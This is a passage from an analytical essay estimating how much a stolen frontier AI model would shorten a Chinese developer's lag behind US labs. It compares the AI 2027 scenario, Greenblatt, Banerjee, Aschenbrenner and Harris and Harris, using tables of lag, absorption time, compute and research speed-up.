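| August 2027 | Works towards Agent-4 | 25 | 2 months behind, with a research speed of 10 |

*AI 2027* forecast the six-month lag in mid-2026. The only comparison it gives, in a footnote, is the gap between o1 and R1, which Kokotajlo's team thought was wider than the release dates suggest. That is thin evidence, but the forecast was fairly accurate.

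In the scenario, China could also increase its research speed "by nearly 50%" if it stole Agent-1 in early 2026. The footnote to that figure doesn't show how it was derived, but it most likely comes from OpenBrain's own gain in research speed from Agent-1.

A thief would gain that much only if the models it already had gave it almost no help. That is doubtful even within the scenario, where several public models, one of them open-weight, already match OpenBrain's previous model. If those models made Chinese research 1.2 times as fast, stealing Agent-1 would speed it up by a further 25% (1.5 ÷ 1.2). By the formula for lasting gain, four months with Agent-1 would then be worth 0.8 months, compared with 1.3 months if the existing models gave no help.

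In the scenario, China's leaders suspect that they will get only one chance to steal a model, so they wait for Agent-2. After the theft, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over a mixture of mostly inferior chips. Agent-2 does much of the software adaptation, and "within a month or so" DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs. A strong Chinese developer would plausibly need one to four months to do this in 2026. The fast end of that range is easier to believe with help from Agent-2, because it is almost as good as the best human engineers.

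### Two months behind, or almost three years

By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind but works at only about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain's speed rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, for an average of about 17, so the capability gap is:

2 × 17 = 34 ordinary months

That is almost three years of algorithmic research without AI. In mid-2026, when it was six months behind and OpenBrain's research ran at about 1.5 times the normal speed, the gap was about nine months of such research. The capability gap has almost quadrupled since then, even though the calendar lag has fallen by two thirds.

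This counts only progress in algorithms. Growth in computing power accounts for the other half of normal progress. If that is included, OpenBrain's overall progress averages about nine times the normal pace, and the gap in August equals 18 months of progress at the normal pace.

DeepCent could stay two months behind OpenBrain, even though a rival working at half the leader's pace would normally keep falling further behind on the calendar. Its speed of 10 in August matches OpenBrain's in June, so it covers the same ground as fast as OpenBrain did. The capability gap would still grow by about 15 months of ordinary progress every month. Kokotajlo's team expected the calendar gap to lengthen too, because new export controls would cut DeepCent's supply of chips.

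The fall in DeepCent's lag from six months to two does not measure how much time the theft saved. The scenario has no version in which China fails to steal Agent-2, so it doesn't show how far behind DeepCent would have been by August without the theft. China's spies also pass on algorithmic secrets throughout, including the design of Agent-3, and these account for some of the fall.

### What has changed since the scenario

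In July 2025, Kokotajlo's team pushed back its median date for an AI that can do the work of the best programmers by a year and a half. In November it added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, though its median dates had been later. In December it replaced a graph of AI's progress after finding a mistake in how it had drawn the curve.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes the team's forecasts, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

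In their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the scenario with events and found that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They judged the six-month lag "basically right". The Epoch index put the lag at about four months, but they thought this might be too low, since it would mean China already had a model as good as Mythos Preview. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

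AI's help with research was the furthest behind schedule in that comparison, but METR's work at Anthropic in October has since changed that assessment. The research speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times estimated above for Anthropic equals or exceeds what OpenBrain gets from the last version of Agent-1 at the end of 2026.

In the scenario, DeepCent gets half as much computing power as OpenBrain because China merges its AI companies and pools their chips. As far as Kokotajlo and Lifland know, that has not happened. A real Chinese company is more likely to have a tenth as much computing power as the leader. By Redwood's formula, that alone would cut DeepCent's research speed from half of OpenBrain's to about a quarter.

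In the scenario, OpenBrain is also three to nine months ahead of its American rivals in late 2025, whereas the top real American developers were about two months apart in 2026. The leading companies' actual security is weaker than the scenario assumed for mid-2026, which makes an early theft more likely but doesn't change how much time it would save.

The team's numbers are more useful than most because it published dated predictions and later graded them, including those that failed. But Kokotajlo wants governments to take fast AI progress seriously, and a dramatic scenario serves that aim. The scenario is also much more speculative after 2026. The team thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than it described.

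### Greenblatt and Banerjee

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, expects theft to remove most differences between American and Chinese models. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt argues that if powerful AI arrives soon, American companies will not have secured it in time. China would then probably steal the first models that make AI research staff ten times as productive, and then models that can replace human experts. Only much later models would be safe. Greenblatt expects that the United States would likewise steal China's models if China were ahead.

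The gap between the two countries would then depend on their computing power, how quickly each adapts a stolen model, and how well each uses it. Greenblatt considers computing power the most important, because the AI itself can help with the other two. DeepSeek's success is relevant mainly because it suggests that Chinese engineers would adapt a stolen model quickly. Greenblatt gives no figure in months. Despite predicting that theft will succeed, Greenblatt still favours better security.

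Banerjee thinks the value of a theft depends on which model the thief takes. If open-weight models are only "a couple months behind" the best closed ones, a thief gains little from the weights of a released model. A buyer might pay more than $100 million for them, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much. A thief would also struggle to sell access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and can serve customers more cheaply.

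Banerjee's example of a valuable theft is the unreleased model mentioned earlier, which makes research five times as fast. The example better explains how a thief could catch up than how it could overtake the leader, since the leader has the same model. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, with seven minutes of dictation and an hour of editing, so its numbers are illustrations more than forecasts.

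### Warnings from 2024 and 2025

Aschenbrenner gave the best-known warning in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much. He worried most about the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just before progress sped up sharply. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the model immediately, and "any lead the US had would vanish".

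He came closest to giving a number when he answered people who thought the United States would stay slightly ahead anyway. He argued that a lead of one to two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, but that a lead of one to two months would not. He also thought China might build more computing power than the United States and take fewer precautions.

By October 2026 the United States still had about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak crucial breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026 with the United States still ahead. His main warning remains untested, because no company has yet fully automated its research.

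Aschenbrenner had a personal stake in the subject. OpenAI had dismissed him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) mentions the dismissal and makes an even stronger claim than Aschenbrenner's, that until the United States secures its AI companies, "there is no lead for us to lose".

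In a year-long investigation, Harris and Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. They argue that China's government might learn of a new capability before the American government does, because Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies aren't allowed to. That could be true even if OpenAI and Anthropic remain months ahead of every Chinese company.

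Harris and Harris also report that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it is true, the thefts have not let Chinese companies release equal models, since their releases trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to late 2025. A state could be keeping stolen models for its own use, in which case they would not appear in public tests. Harris and Harris want a heavily secured national project to build superintelligence, and the case for one is stronger if the lead is already gone than if a theft would shrink it by a few months.

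### Why the estimates differ

A dash in the table means that the analyst gives no usable figure or description.

| Analyst | Lag before | Absorption time | Thief's compute, compared with the leader's | Research speed-up | Lag after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 6 months | A month or so | Half | 3 from Agent-2 at first, 10 by August | 2 months |
| Greenblatt | – | Shorter as AI improves | The main remaining difference | 10 for staff productivity | Almost none between models |
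| Banerjee, released model | A couple of months | – | – | – | Little change |
| Banerjee, unreleased model | – | – | – | 5 | Thief could overtake |
| *Situational Awareness* | 1 to 2 years with good security | Almost none | Possibly more | Full automation | None, or 1 to 2 months |
| Harris and Harris | No secure lead | – | – | – | None |
| The Cipher Brief | 7 to 10 months | – | Less | – | Parity, with no date |

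The estimates depend most on how much the stolen model is assumed to speed up research. Banerjee and Aschenbrenner each reach opposite conclusions for different models, and both consider the model that speeds up research the valuable one. Neither really disagrees with people who think stealing an ordinary chatbot would achieve little.

For analysts who expect a large speed-up, the effect of a theft depends most on the thief's computing power. Aschenbrenner thought China could match or exceed American computing power, so nothing would hold the thief back. Kokotajlo's team assumed DeepCent would have half of OpenBrain's computing power and concluded that it would stay close but work more slowly. Redwood's formula implies that a thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do research at about 35% of the leader's speed, even with an identical model. The evidence from 2026 is closest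 to the one-tenth case, which counts against the idea that a theft would erase the lead.

Ord's argument about running costs supports the same conclusion. Ord adds that the cost of training an equally capable model, which a thief avoids, has been falling about fourfold a year.

The time needed to absorb a stolen model matters a great deal for a close follower, though it matters less in most of these arguments. If the follower is two months behind and absorption takes two months, the theft saves no time, and Banerjee's verdict on released models is right. At the measured lag of about six months, the same absorption time would leave a saving of about four months.

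### Three cases

The formulas from the earlier sections give a figure for each kind of theft. All three cases assume that the follower is a strong Chinese developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power and a public lag of six months. They also assume that the leader uses each new model for two months before releasing it, while the follower releases its models as soon as they are ready. The follower is therefore eight months behind, counted from the day the leader finishes training.

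In the first case, the thief takes a model on the day of its release. In the second, it takes the model two months earlier, on the day training ends. The third is the same as the second except that the model triples research speed, as Agent-2 does. The thief needs two months to absorb a released model but three to absorb an unreleased one, because it has no public version to check its copy against. The thief's own models already make its research 1.5 times as fast.

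| | Released model | Unreleased model | Unreleased model that triples research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until the follower would have an equal model (*R*) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Absorption time in months (*A*) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Time saved in months (*R* − *A*)** | **4** | **5** | **5** |
| Research speed-up with the stolen model | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| **Lasting gain in months** | **1.3** | **1.6** | **2.5** |
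| Lag when the thief starts using it, in months | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability gap at that point, in ordinary months | 9 | 7 | 9 |

In the first case, the lasting gain is 4 × (1 − 1.5 ÷ 2.2). The capability gaps are based on a constant research speed for the leader.

Taking an unreleased model saves only one month more than taking a released one, because the thief gets the model two months earlier but needs an extra month to check it. The difference is larger for a thief that wants help with its own research, because it may already be using the released model through customer accounts. The weights would let it use that model more freely and in secret, but it could get part of the 1.3-month lasting gain without stealing them.

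Stealing a model that triples research speed raises the lasting gain to two and a half months. That is probably an overestimate, because the gain depends on how much better the stolen model is than the follower's own models, which should also have improved by the time such a model exists. If they already doubled the follower's research speed, the gain would fall to 1.7 months, about the same as in the second case.

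The results depend heavily on the lag and the absorption time. If the public lag is three to nine months and absorption takes one to four months, stealing a released model saves zero to eight months. Stealing an unreleased model, with a month added to absorption, saves zero to nine months. An American rival two months behind would save nothing in any of the three cases.

In each of these thefts, the thief is still three or four months behind when it starts using the model. The gap is two months in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent has more chips, absorbs the stolen model faster and has spies who keep supplying new secrets.

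A follower that can no longer copy what leading companies release is still the exception. If it had eight months of the leader's work to repeat, stealing the unreleased model would save it about 20 months by Redwood's formula, or 13 to 37 months with the other exponents. The theft would save this much only if all the leading American developers kept their best models private, because the follower could start copying any equal model that one of them released.
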